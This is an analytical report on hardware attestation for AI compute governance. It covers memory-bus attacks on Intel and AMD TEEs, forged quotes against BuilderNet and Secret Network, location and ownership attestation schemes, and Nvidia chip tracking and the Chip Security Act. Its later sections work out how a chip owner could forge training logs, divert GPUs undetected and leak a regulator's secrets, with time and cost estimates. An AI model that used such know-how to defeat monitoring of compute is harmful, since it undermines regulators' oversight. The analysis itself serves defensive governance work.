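CENSUS also checked whether a client could find out what the measurements stood for. It rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source code and got the same measurement as Intel's version. It could not do this for the TDX Module, because Intel offered no way for outsiders to reproduce it. Google provided a tool to check the firmware that starts the virtual machine, but not its source code. So even when no quote is forged, the verifier has to trust Intel or Google for some of the values on its approved list.

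### Cloud evidence that depends on the quote

A verifier who no longer trusts TDX quotes might ask the cloud provider for separate evidence. Many providers offer a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a software version of a security chip that records which software a computer starts and signs the record. Chuang and colleagues' attack on BuilderNet shows why this second signature may add less assurance than it seems to.

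BuilderNet helps assemble transactions into blocks on the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars each month. Whoever assembles a block can profit from seeing the transactions first, for example by buying just before a large purchase that will raise the price and selling just after, which is called frontrunning. BuilderNet runs its software in TDX virtual machines to prevent server operators from doing this. With forged quotes, Chuang and colleagues could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets, and a dishonest operator could have used the same method to frontrun users without detection.

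They did this on a test installation, so no users lost money, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The post says they also submitted a forged quote to a program by the company Automata that checks quotes on a blockchain. The quote contained nonsensical measurements, but the program accepted it as valid at Intel's highest level.

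BuilderNet could also use evidence from virtual TPMs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The TPM signed this evidence with a different key from the one that signed the TDX quote, but the verifier accepted the TPM's key because the quote authenticated it. Someone who could forge the quote could therefore substitute their own TPM key and sign the TPM evidence too, so the second signature added no protection against such an attacker.

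Google does this differently. According to Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, Google's own certificate authority signs the certificate for each virtual TPM, and the certificate names the virtual machine and the customer's project. A forger outside Google's cloud could not produce this certificate with a stolen PCK alone, because signing it requires Google's key.

That is a real improvement for a company that rents servers from Google. It is much less useful to a regulator who wants to know what Google itself is training, because Google would be signing the evidence. The same is true of any chip owner that runs its own cloud. The cloud provider's signature can show that a server belongs to the provider, but the regulator already knows that.

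### Secrets that attestation does not protect

Secret Network is a blockchain that runs programs on encrypted data inside SGX enclaves. Its cryptocurrency was worth a total of $57 million when Chuang and colleagues wrote. All the computers that validate its transactions share one master key, which each keeps in an enclave. A new computer has to pass attestation before it receives the key. The test on Secret Network did not involve a forged quote.

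Chuang and colleagues could have used their stolen PCK to pass the attestation with a fake enclave, but they instead ran the genuine enclave and watched its memory bus. From the ciphertext, they recovered the private key that the enclave uses when receiving secrets from the rest of the network, and they used it to obtain the master key. The master key leaked even though the attestation was correct that a real SGX processor was running the approved software.

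A better way of issuing quotes would therefore not have protected the network. The damage also extended well beyond one computer, because the master key unlocked the confidential data of every program on the network.

The designers of a training log could limit the damage by giving each server its own signing key. If all the servers in a cluster shared one key, an owner who extracted it from a single server could sign false logs for the whole cluster.

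## How chip vendors, cloud providers and service operators responded

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the processors that Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacked. Both companies said they had never promised that the processors would withstand an interposer on the memory bus. Operators of services that rely on these processors have sought other protections, mostly by trying to establish whose building a server is in.

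### What Intel and AMD announced

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM in one announcement. It said both attacks fall outside the protection its memory encryption offers, citing the 2021 paper by Johnson and colleagues, and that it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. When Chuang and colleagues published TEE.fail on 28 October 2025, extending the attacks to DDR5, Intel said its position had not changed.

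AMD plans no mitigations for Battering RAM or TEE.fail, citing Table 1 of its white paper in both cases. In its Battering RAM bulletin, AMD-SB-3024, dated 30 September 2025, AMD accepts that an attacker with administrator rights and access to the motherboard could compromise both the confidentiality and the integrity of a virtual machine. The TEE.fail bulletin, AMD-SB-3040, followed on 28 October. AMD had earlier repaired BadRAM, which also starts with physical access to the hardware, so it does sometimes go beyond its stated scope.

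Intel decided not to issue a CVE for WireTap, so the many companies that track flaws in their equipment by CVE number will not find it by searching for open CVEs.

Intel could not easily produce a patch even if it wanted to. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* states that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption by updating microcode, the low-level instructions that it can change after selling a processor. The paper's author, who works at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, gives no technical argument. But the claim fits what Intel has published about the design, because freshness requires trusted storage, which an update cannot add to a finished chip. The author concludes that the weakness will last as long as the hardware does.

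Intel recommends its optional integrity mode against attacks that use aliases, but this does not address WireTap or TEE.fail. The rest of its advice in effect leaves others to guard the server and prove that they are guarding it. Intel says that relying parties, meaning anyone who acts on an attestation, "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting." It adds that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates that belong to them.

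### Public claims and the case for a narrow scope

Many people had understood TEEs to offer more protection than this. The security writer Bruce Schneier accepted that the attacks need physical access, but replied that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) also repeats his earlier description of a TEE as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it, which can keep a cloud provider from seeing the computations it runs. Taken literally, this includes keeping out the provider's technicians, who have physical access when they replace memory modules.

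Intel's marketing can be read in a similar way. Its *Platform Security Report* (2026) advertises "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads through confidential computing combined with TDX Connect, a feature for attaching devices such as GPUs to a TDX virtual machine. The phrase may refer only to the path between CPU and GPU. A buyer who took it to cover the whole server would be wrong, according to Intel's own announcements a few months earlier.

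There is still a reasonable case for the vendors' scope. Rob Stubbs, a reader who replied to Schneier, argued that TEEs mainly protect data from malicious software on the same machine and confirm which code is running. He wrote that a CPU can hardly protect a whole server against every physical threat. That would take tamper-resistant casings like those of hardware security modules, the devices that banks and certificate authorities use to hold keys.

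The memory overhead of a software workaround also supports his argument. Another reader quoted a stopgap the researchers suggested, in which software places a 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of data before encryption. The ciphertext of each 16-byte block would then stop repeating, but the protected data would take up twice as much memory, and the owner could still put an old block back.

The vendors can also cite the physical security of the data centres that house most of these servers. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a Google data centre has armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to get an interposer past these controls, fit it to a working server and return to collect the recording. Several people would probably know about the attack, and any of them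 might disclose it.

Dionna Glaze, who drove Google's work on firmware transparency until she left for Apple in 2025, sees a more modest purpose for confidential computing than Schneier does. She says it is for making "compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive", and considers it a mistake to stop treating the host as trusted. On this view, the technology helps a cloud provider resist demands for customer data but does not protect customers from a provider that wants to betray them.

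When the vendors define which attacks are in scope, they assume that the server is in a guarded building. I think that assumption is reasonable, but their attestation gives the verifier no way to check it. As Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains, a report certifies the CPU model, the microcode version and the software at launch, but contains no evidence of where the processor is. A server in a garage can produce the same report as one in a Google data centre.

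### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far, using their own machines or test installations. The WireTap team demonstrated its attack against four blockchain networks: Secret Network, Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE. The team joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation and received the network's master secret. Neither vendor mentions a criminal case in its announcements, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* lists only researchers' demonstrations in its survey of affected services.

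The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has used these attacks. An operator who attacks their own server doesn't have to break in anywhere and leaves few traces. Operators also have a financial motive, because nearly half of Ethereum's blocks now come from systems that use trusted computing, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026). Trades based on stolen transaction data would appear on a public blockchain, but they would not show how the operator had learned what to buy.

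### Lists of approved CPUs

The services that the researchers had attacked responded by restricting who could join, instead of admitting anyone with a valid quote. The WireTap team had recommended "not allowing arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes", which conflicts with the purpose of networks built to let anyone join. Every network that published a response either already had such restrictions or added them, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

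Blockchain services had more reason to act than ordinary cloud customers. A company that rents servers from Google has a contract with Google and can sue. Flashbots points out that the users of a blockchain service are often anonymous competitors who have no contract with whoever runs the hardware, so they depend on what the attestation can prove.

Four measures try to add what the quote leaves out:

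| Measure | Who vouches for the machine | Attack it stops | What it still assumes | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved CPUs | The service or a cloud provider | Forged quotes made with keys from unlisted machines | Nobody has copied a key from a listed machine | In use |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | The server's owner, or a company acting for it | The same | The owner's records are accurate and the machine stays guarded | Draft specification and Intel tools |
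| Data Center Execution Assurance | The data-centre operator, alongside Intel | Passing off a cloud server's TPM evidence as a local machine's | The CPU and TPM keys are safe and the machine stays guarded | Prototype on Google Cloud |
| Proof of Cloud | Human witnesses | Forged quotes made with keys from unchecked machines | The witnesses are honest and nobody tampers with the machine later | Human checks only |

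A list of approved CPUs works because every Intel quote carries an identifier for the machine, such as the Platform Provisioning ID. An attacker who extracts the PCK of a server in a garage can forge a quote with any measurement, but must attach that server's PCK certificate or the signatures will not match. Intel signed that certificate, which includes the identifier, so the service rejects the quote if the garage server is not on the list.

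The list does not protect against a key from a server on it. It also does not show what happened to a server before it joined, so a key that the operator copied earlier would still work.

Services apply the idea in different ways. BuilderNet restricts access by network address. Secret Network lets a computer join without manual approval if Microsoft's signature shows that it runs on Azure. Other computers must be on a list or be approved by a vote of the network's members. Some services admit a machine after only a standard check of its quote, such as the one Automata's software performs on eleven public blockchains. These services remain exposed to forged quotes.

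### Platform Ownership Endorsement

Keeping a list by hand is manageable for a few dozen servers. For larger fleets, Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) gives the owner a standard way to make a signed statement about each machine. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), all of Intel, specify its format in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards.

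According to Flashbots, POE uses two identifiers. The Processor Registration ID permanently identifies a processor. The Platform Instance Identity (PIID) identifies the assembled server, which generates it when it first starts and replaces it after a factory reset. An operator records the permanent IDs of the processors it buys. When a server first starts, Intel signs a manifest that links its PIID to the processors inside. The operator checks those processors' IDs against its records, then signs an endorsement stating that the machine with this PIID belongs to a named owner.

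The verifier receives the endorsement separately from the quote and accepts the pair if:

- the endorsement carries a valid signature from an issuer the verifier trusts;
- the date falls within the validity period of both the endorsement and the issuer's certificates;
- the PIID in the endorsement is identical to the one in the quote;
- the verifier's own policy allows the named owner.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Intel's software reports the owner's name but does not check whether that owner is acceptable, and Bronk and colleagues let each verifier decide which issuers to trust. The issuer and the owner can be different companies. A verifier who checks only that the endorsement is valid would accept one from any issuer on its trusted list, for any owner.

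Factory resets make POE more useful than a fixed list. If an operator suspects that someone has copied a server's key, it can reset the server, which gives it a new PIID, and endorse that PIID. Quotes forged with the old key still carry the old PIID, so the verifier can reject them once the old endorsement is no longer current.

Until then, the old endorsement stays valid. The specification has no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. In the draft's example, the endorsement runs from 2 June 2026 to 2 June 2031. If the operator sold that server in June 2028 without resetting it, the buyer could pass it off as the operator's machine for three more years. The operator could revoke the certificate that signed the endorsement, but this would cancel every other endorsement signed under it. Bronk and colleagues therefore suggest shorter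 lifetimes and separate certificates for separate fleets.

An endorsement contains an identifier, the owner's name and two dates, but no information about physical security where the machine is kept. The verifier infers from the owner's name that the machine is well guarded. That may be a fair inference for Google or Microsoft, but the verifier would want to know more about an unknown hosting company.

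The tools are recent. Benny_Intel announced the first version of the generator, which could extract the identifiers, in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a notice on Intel's user forum. By July 2026, Bronk and colleagues listed an open-source generator that also builds and signs endorsements, and an open-source program that checks them. They do not name any cloud provider that issues endorsements.

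Providers may have a reason to wait, because Intel has described a later version in which the quote includes the endorsement. The Ritual author expects operators to hold off until then rather than build a system they would soon replace. AMD has announced nothing equivalent for SEV-SNP, although Flashbots sees no technical barrier to another manufacturer adopting the design.

### Data Center Execution Assurance

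A POE identifies a server's owner but not the hypervisor running on it. A dishonest administrator could install a modified hypervisor on an endorsed machine and use it to spy on virtual machines through side channels, such as their patterns of memory use. Flashbots helped design Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to cover the host's software as well as its location.

DCEA adds a second chain of evidence from a TPM. The TPM stores its record of started software in registers that software cannot simply overwrite. Each new program changes a register's value as follows:

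*R*<sub>new</sub> = *H*(*R*<sub>old</sub> ‖ *m*)

Here *H* is a hash function and *m* is the hash of the program about to start. The final value depends on every program in the sequence and their order, so a modified hypervisor changes it, and no program that runs later can restore the expected value.

On a server that a customer rents whole, the protocol has four steps:

1. The server starts in a special Intel mode that resets the relevant registers. It then records the firmware in register 17, and the host operating system and the virtual TPM's software in register 18.
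2. The TPM creates a signing key and locks it to the approved values of those registers. A certificate from the data-centre operator ties the TPM to the operator.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the TPM's public key into its TDX quote.
4. The verifier sends random challenges and gets back the quote and a statement signed by the TPM. It checks that the quote names the right TPM key and that the measurements in the two agree.

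DCEA is meant to stop an attacker who runs the virtual machine in a basement and forwards its TPM requests to a genuine cloud server. Its designers say the basement machine's quote will refer to a different TPM key from the one the cloud server's TPM signed with. The verifier can also set a time limit on the answers, because forwarding requests between two sites adds delay.

This protection depends on a genuine quote, and Flashbots assumes that the keys inside the CPU and the TPM are safe. An attacker with a stolen PCK can put anything in a forged quote, including the hash of a TPM key in a rented cloud server. That server would still have to run approved host software and sign the verifier's challenge in time, but renting one is easy. Flashbots reports no test against a forged quote. POE resists this attack better because the forger cannot change the PIID that comes with the stolen key.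 POE and DCEA would work well together, with POE identifying the hardware and DCEA checking the host's software.

DCEA is also harder to deploy. Its designers have a prototype on Google Cloud, which offers TDX and TPM access. Other providers would have to give customers TPM access and support the special start-up mode, and they may not want to reveal so much about how their systems work. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks registers like those TDX uses to record software as it runs, so an AMD version would need a workaround.

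### Proof of Cloud

Some operators will not sign anything, so an alliance called Proof of Cloud sends people to check instead. (Flashbots also uses the phrase for the general idea of proving that a server is in a known data centre.) At Level 1, the only level in operation at the time of the Ritual review, human witnesses confirm that a particular processor is under a particular provider's control. The blockchain projects Secret, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion announced in their responses to TEE.fail that they would work on Proof of Cloud together. Phala, whose dstack software accepted the forged quotes, is also taking part.

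The alliance plans two more levels. Level 2 would use DCEA's method of linking the quote to a TPM, and Level 3 would monitor machines continuously. These would address the main weakness of Level 1, which is that the verifier relies for months on what a witness saw on one day. In its charter, the alliance also promises a public register that members can add entries to but not delete them from. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, outsiders could not yet search it.

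Proof of Cloud requires witnesses to check each CPU separately, which the author thinks will not scale. A data centre with 1,000 two-processor servers would need 2,000 checks, plus another each time the operator replaced a processor. But Proof of Cloud is the only one of the four measures in the table designed so that the evidence doesn't have to come from the operator or the service.

### What Azure, Google Cloud and AWS sign

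The three largest cloud providers already offer some evidence of location. They differ in how closely it is connected to the CPU's attestation:

| Service | Evidence of location | Connection to the CPU's attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, TDX and SEV-SNP | Microsoft's certificate for the virtual TPM's key | Linked, but the CPU measures Microsoft's software and not the customer's system |
| Google Cloud, TDX and SEV-SNP | Google's certificate for the virtual TPM | Nothing in the CPU's report identifies Google |
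| Google Confidential Space | A token signed by Google | Google checks the CPU's report on the customer's behalf |
| AWS Nitro | The attestation itself, signed by AWS | No Intel or AMD attestation |

On Azure, Microsoft places a program called a paravisor between the hypervisor and the customer's operating system. The TDX measurement covers the paravisor, which manages a virtual TPM that records what the customer's system starts. The TPM's key has a certificate from Microsoft, which shows that the machine is in Azure. A verifier gets this assurance only by tracing the certificate back to Microsoft, instead of trusting the key because of the quote, as in the BuilderNet test. Microsoft has published the paravisor's source code, but customers cannot confirm that the running version matches it.

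Google uses Intel's attestation unmodified, which makes it easier to check but means it does not include Google's name. Google publishes and signs the firmware that starts its virtual machines, but the Ritual author notes that anyone could run the same firmware in a basement and get a TDX quote that looks as if it came from Google. Google's separate certificate for the virtual TPM does not solve this, because nothing in the quote links it to that certificate. The author reported in 2026 that Google was working on a link through the Platform Provisioning ID that might be ready by the middle of the year.

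Confidential Space avoids the problem because Google itself checks the hardware and signs the result. Customers can use it only for programs packaged as containers, and they have to trust Google's result.

Nitro is the simplest to verify, but the author does not consider it a hardware TEE. AWS isolates the customer's program with its own hypervisor and signs a single document that covers both the program and the fact that it runs on AWS. A stolen PCK can't be used to forge it, because the document doesn't rely on Intel's keys. The author says Nitro does not protect against an AWS employee with access to the server.

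### The operator as guard

All this evidence concerns where a machine is and who owns it. It doesn't show whether the owner tampers with the machine, and a cloud provider can do so without opening it. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the virtual machine's operating system will run with access to all of its memory. An attack called BadAML exploits this, and Edgeless Systems reproduced it on an SEV-SNP server. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes no signed reference values for its tables, so a customer has nothing to compare them with.

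An insider could also attack the memory bus. The author estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, which is longer than the three minutes Goodin reported but still short enough for a maintenance visit. A government could also force the provider to cooperate. The author's example is the national security letter, which the US government uses to demand records while forbidding the recipient to disclose the demand. It issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. Because they only demand records, their number is a poor guide to how often providers are forced to tamper with servers.

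Using several operators makes false results easier to detect but can make leaks more likely. Suppose five operators in different countries run the same program, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being dishonest. If the verifier compares their results, a false result goes unnoticed only if all five are dishonest and agree on it. The chance that all five are dishonest is about one in three million. But if all five hold the same secret, any one of them can leak it, and the chance that at least one is dishonest is about 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single operator. Cryptographers can divide a secret so that no operator ever holds all of it, but computing on the pieces is slower and requires sending much more data between the sites.

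Flashbots acknowledges that DCEA still relies on the cloud provider to protect the hardware and issue correct certificates, and that POE relies on the provider's inventory. A dishonest provider could let an accomplice take an endorsed server away without resetting it, and the server would keep producing evidence that it was in the data centre. The provider could also extract the PCK from a server in the data centre, remove the interposer and then sign an accurate endorsement, since the server does belong to the provider and has never left the building.

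## Which governance claims fail when the chip owner is the attacker

A provider that copies its own server's PCK and then truthfully certifies that it owns the server can get past most of the checks services now use. A verifier of AI training might want to confirm that a GPU is a genuine chip with approved firmware, that it is in a stated place, that it ran only the declared job, or that its owner cannot read secrets other people put on the server. Different keys sign the evidence for these claims, so a copied PCK undermines some claims much more than others.

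Nobody has published an attack on a working governance system. Chuang and colleagues ran the closest tests, on blockchain and AI-hosting software, so parts of the table below are inferences from their results. The table assumes Intel hosts.

| Claim | Key that signs the evidence | What an owner with a stolen PCK can do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPU is genuine and has approved firmware | The GPU's own attestation key | Present a report from a different genuine GPU, but not forge one | Demonstrated on dstack |
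| The GPU is in a stated place | The GPU's key, if the GPU answers the timing test | Nothing, unless the host CPU's key signs the answer | Inferred |
| The GPU ran only the declared job | An attestation key that the PCK certifies | Write the whole record | Forged quotes demonstrated, forged training records inferred |
| The owner cannot read other people's secrets | An attestation key that the PCK certifies | Receive the secrets on an unprotected machine | Demonstrated on a BuilderNet test installation, inferred for a regulator's secrets |

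Nobody has published a way to extract the attestation key from AMD's newest servers. An owner with AMD hosts would instead have to steal keys from the software inside the virtual machine, as Chuang and colleagues did with OpenSSL.

### A genuine GPU with approved firmware

This claim is the least affected, because the GPU's signature doesn't depend on the PCK. The relay on dstack undermines only the further conclusion that the GPU belongs to the server being examined.

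Even this assurance depends on how the GPU attestations reach the verifier. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a system by Tinfoil, a company that offers private access to AI models. A small program in the confidential virtual machine collects attestations from the GPUs at start-up and adds the outcome to the report that the CPU signs. This is convenient for customers, but a verifier that saw only the outcome would be relying on the CPU's signature for the claim that the GPUs had passed. An owner with a stolen PCK could then report a pass without having any Nvidia GPUs. A verifier can avoid this by choosing the challenge and asking for the GPU's original signed report.

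The claim also depends on the GPU's key staying secret, and Nvidia's protections were not designed to stop a hostile owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes an earlier RAND report, which found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The dstack test is no evidence that the key is safe, because the attack did not need the key.

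### A stated location

Most proposals for checking a chip's location rely on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the GPU an unpredictable number. The GPU signs it and sends it back, and the landmark measures the time *t* that this takes. If *c* is the speed of light, the distance *d* to the GPU cannot be more than

*d* = *c*·*t* / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the GPU within 1,500 kilometres. (Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the real distance is usually much shorter.)

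The owner can delay the reply to make the GPU seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. The method therefore works even if the owner controls all the software on the host. Its weak point is the GPU's signing time. If the landmark allows 20 milliseconds for signing and the GPU needs only 5, the other 15 could hide up to 2,250 kilometres of extra distance.

The landmark locates the key rather than the chip. A GPU's key stays in the GPU unless someone extracts it, so locating the key also locates the chip. But if a designer let the confidential virtual machine answer instead, with a TDX quote as its signature, the key and the server could be in different places. The owner could copy the PCK to a cheap computer in an approved data centre in Malaysia and ship the server to another country. Nobody has tried this, but a copied PCK does work on a different computer.

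Researchers disagree about how close chip location verification is to practical use. Ansari rates software versions as achievable in the near term and cites an estimate that they would need several dozen landmarks and cost less than $1 million over several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration with H100s. But *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) repeats an earlier review's finding that no reliable method exists and none of the proposals is mature.

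### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced software that does something like this, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, mainly to help data-centre operators monitor their GPUs. According to press accounts, it relies on the GPU's own key. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, written before the release, said the feature used the GPU's confidential-computing functions and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which draws on The Register, adds that the software gathers readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs them with the certificate built into the GPU, and sends them to Nvidia's attestation server.

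Neither account mentions TDX or SEV-SNP, which suggests that a stolen PCK would not let an owner fake a GPU's location. Some doubt remains because Nvidia requires a host TEE for the GPU's full confidential mode, and neither account makes clear whether the location check needs that mode. Even if it does, the GPU would still have to sign the response to the check.

According to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, the customer installs and manages the program that collects the readings. If that program also measures network delay, the owner could use their control of the host to alter the measurement before the GPU signs it. If Nvidia's server measures the delay instead, the owner can only increase it.

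Jacobs thought the software would do little against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia has since removed that choice for many of them. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that the software covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia plans to inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery, but the software cannot switch a GPU off, and Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse to comply.

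The Chip Security Act, which members of both US parties introduced in May 2025, would require this kind of check for exported chips. The bill does not specify a technology, so it does not depend on a host TEE, although the Commerce Department could introduce that dependence in the detailed rules.

Reports differ on what the Chip Security Act would require. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a release from a committee whose chairman supports the bill, said that it would require location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that it would not force companies to adopt location tracking or remote shut-off, and would accept some of their existing security practices. Eastland's Bloomberg article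 *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* describes a later version that allows either location tracking or inventory monitoring. A company might satisfy the inventory option with records it keeps itself, which would be a much weaker check on a dishonest owner.

The Act is not yet law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval negotiators needed to include it in the final version, according to Eastland. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law as part of this year's bill.

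In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips (MIT Technology Review, cited in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. The industry's objection is weaker now that Nvidia requires customers abroad to run location software.

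Knowing where a GPU is does not help a verifier find out what it is computing. A GPU in an approved data centre in Malaysia can train a model for anyone who can log in.

### Only the declared job

An owner with a stolen PCK can do the most damage to training logs, because the host CPU signs almost all the evidence. The prototype in *PAL*M* is the closest thing to a working training log. It runs on TDX and an H100 and produces signed claims about AI models for regulators or customers.

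Software in the confidential virtual machine computes hashes of the data, the operation and the resulting model. Training programs often read their data in random order from a disk the owner controls, so the prototype uses a hash that does not depend on the order. The prototype adds an attestation token from the GPU and puts the hashes and the token into a TDX quote. Common operations slow down by less than 11 per cent.

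The designers also used an automated checker to prove that the protocol is secure under their assumptions. They require, among other things, that a malicious prover (the party making the claims) cannot produce false attestations. But they exclude memory-bus interposers and physical swapping of GPUs, which are the best attacks available to a prover that owns the servers. An owner with a stolen PCK would not have to run the prototype. They could hash any dataset and any model, put the hashes into a forged quote and attach a token from a genuine H100.

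The forged record would still have to be believable. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could rerun randomly chosen parts of the training on separate, trusted computers and compare the results. This would expose an invented training job, but an owner could still run the declared job on 60,000 GPUs, record that it used 80,000, and train something else on the other 20,000. Every rerun would match, and the job would only look inefficient. To detect this, the verifier would have to know how fast the job should have run, and Baker and colleagues list that calculation as an unsolved research problem.

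Even genuine quotes do not prove that a GPU did only the declared work, since an owner could switch confidential mode off between jobs. Gloria Z points out that an owner could also hide work by having the hypervisor start a second confidential virtual machine without the monitoring software. Neither virtual machine can see what the other is doing. In her example, an owner diverts 1 per cent of 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. The 100 diverted GPUs together perform 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second and reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 116 days. That total is the strict threshold in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she wrote her analysis as a fellow.

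### Secrets on the owner's server

A regulator might want to test a model for dangerous abilities without showing the owner the questions, because an owner who knew them could train the model to give harmless answers. Another company might rent the owner's servers and want to keep its own model private. In both cases, the outside party relies on an attestation quote to decide whether it is safe to send a secret to the owner's building. Gloria Z recommends releasing a model's decryption keys only after the model's provider has verified the attestation.

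A chip owner with a forged attestation quote passes the check for releasing a secret and receives the secret on an unprotected machine. BuilderNet's configuration secrets leaked this way in the TEE.fail tests. A regulator's test questions would be just as exposed if the regulator relied on the same kind of quote, though nobody has demonstrated this.

The owner could also run the approved software as intended but use a memory-bus attack to recover the private key the virtual machine uses to receive secrets, as Chuang and colleagues did on Secret Network.

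A leaked secret is also harder to remedy than a false training record. A verifier who discovers a forged record after six months can discard it and look for other evidence, but test questions are useless once the chip owner has read them, and another company's model can't be taken back once the owner has copied it. A regulator that relies on today's hosts would do better to send only secrets whose loss would do little harm, such as test questions that it will use once and replace.

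### Ten thousand servers

The cost of deceiving a verifier depends heavily on which quotes the verifier accepts. Suppose an owner has 10,000 Intel servers with eight GPUs each, 80,000 in total. The verifier requires every server to prove, at unpredictable times, that it is running the approved logging software.

If the verifier accepts any valid Intel quote, the owner can open one server, extract its PCK and use that key to forge quotes for all 10,000 servers. The certificates would show the same machine identifier every time, but this verifier does not check it.

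If the verifier keeps a register of the 10,000 machines and requires each quote to match its own machine, the owner must extract every key. The table shows how long that takes if the work continues day and night.

| Time per server | One set of equipment | Twenty sets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 500 hours (21 days) | 25 hours |
| 15 minutes | 2,500 hours (104 days) | 125 hours (5 days) |
| 45 minutes | 7,500 hours (313 days) | 375 hours (16 days) |

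The middle row uses the Ritual author's estimate, and the others use durations from press reports. None includes the time to open a server, fit the interposer and close the server. Even if each server were out of service for a full hour, the owner would lose 10,000 server-hours, or one hour of the whole fleet's output. Twenty sets of equipment would cost less than $20,000.

Registration is still useful, because an owner who wants to forge quotes for the whole fleet must extract 10,000 keys instead of one. But an owner who wants to divert only 1 per cent of the fleet has to forge quotes for just 100 servers. At 15 minutes per server, one set of equipment can extract those keys in 25 hours. At the speed that Gloria Z assumes, the 800 GPUs in those servers would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about two weeks. In 145 days they would reach 10<sup>25</sup>, the level above which the EU's AI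 Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

The verifier also cannot use the register to learn about servers that are not on it, so an owner with a hidden data centre does not need to forge anything there. An owner can also copy a server's key, secretly dismantle the server, and keep producing quotes as if it were still running.

Challenging the 80,000 GPUs directly as well would expose missing GPUs, though not necessarily GPUs that were busy with the wrong job.

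On AMD servers, by contrast, an owner who wanted to falsify every log would need to extract 10,000 keys a day if the logging software created a new signing key daily. At an assumed 15 minutes per key, that would take 105 sets of equipment running continuously. The owner might prefer to leave an interposer in every server, but 10,000 permanent interposers would be far easier for an inspector to find.

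### Would the owner be caught?

An inspector could catch the owner while the interposers are attached. With 20 sets of equipment in use, 20 of the 10,000 servers have an interposer attached at any moment, so an inspector who opened 100 servers at random would have about an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one. Frequent, unannounced inspections would therefore be a meaningful risk for the owner, but only until the work is finished.

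Seals on the server cases would help more, provided the verifier applied them before the owner could copy any keys. The owner has good reasons to open servers, such as replacing faulty memory, so the verifier would have to attend every repair or accept some broken seals. Ansari counts physical inspection among the few methods ready for use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

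Employees may be more likely than inspectors to expose the owner. If each person who knows about the scheme has an independent 2 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent with five people and about 64 per cent with 50. An owner who wants to finish in five days instead of 104 has to involve more technicians, and the hidden training job needs its own staff.

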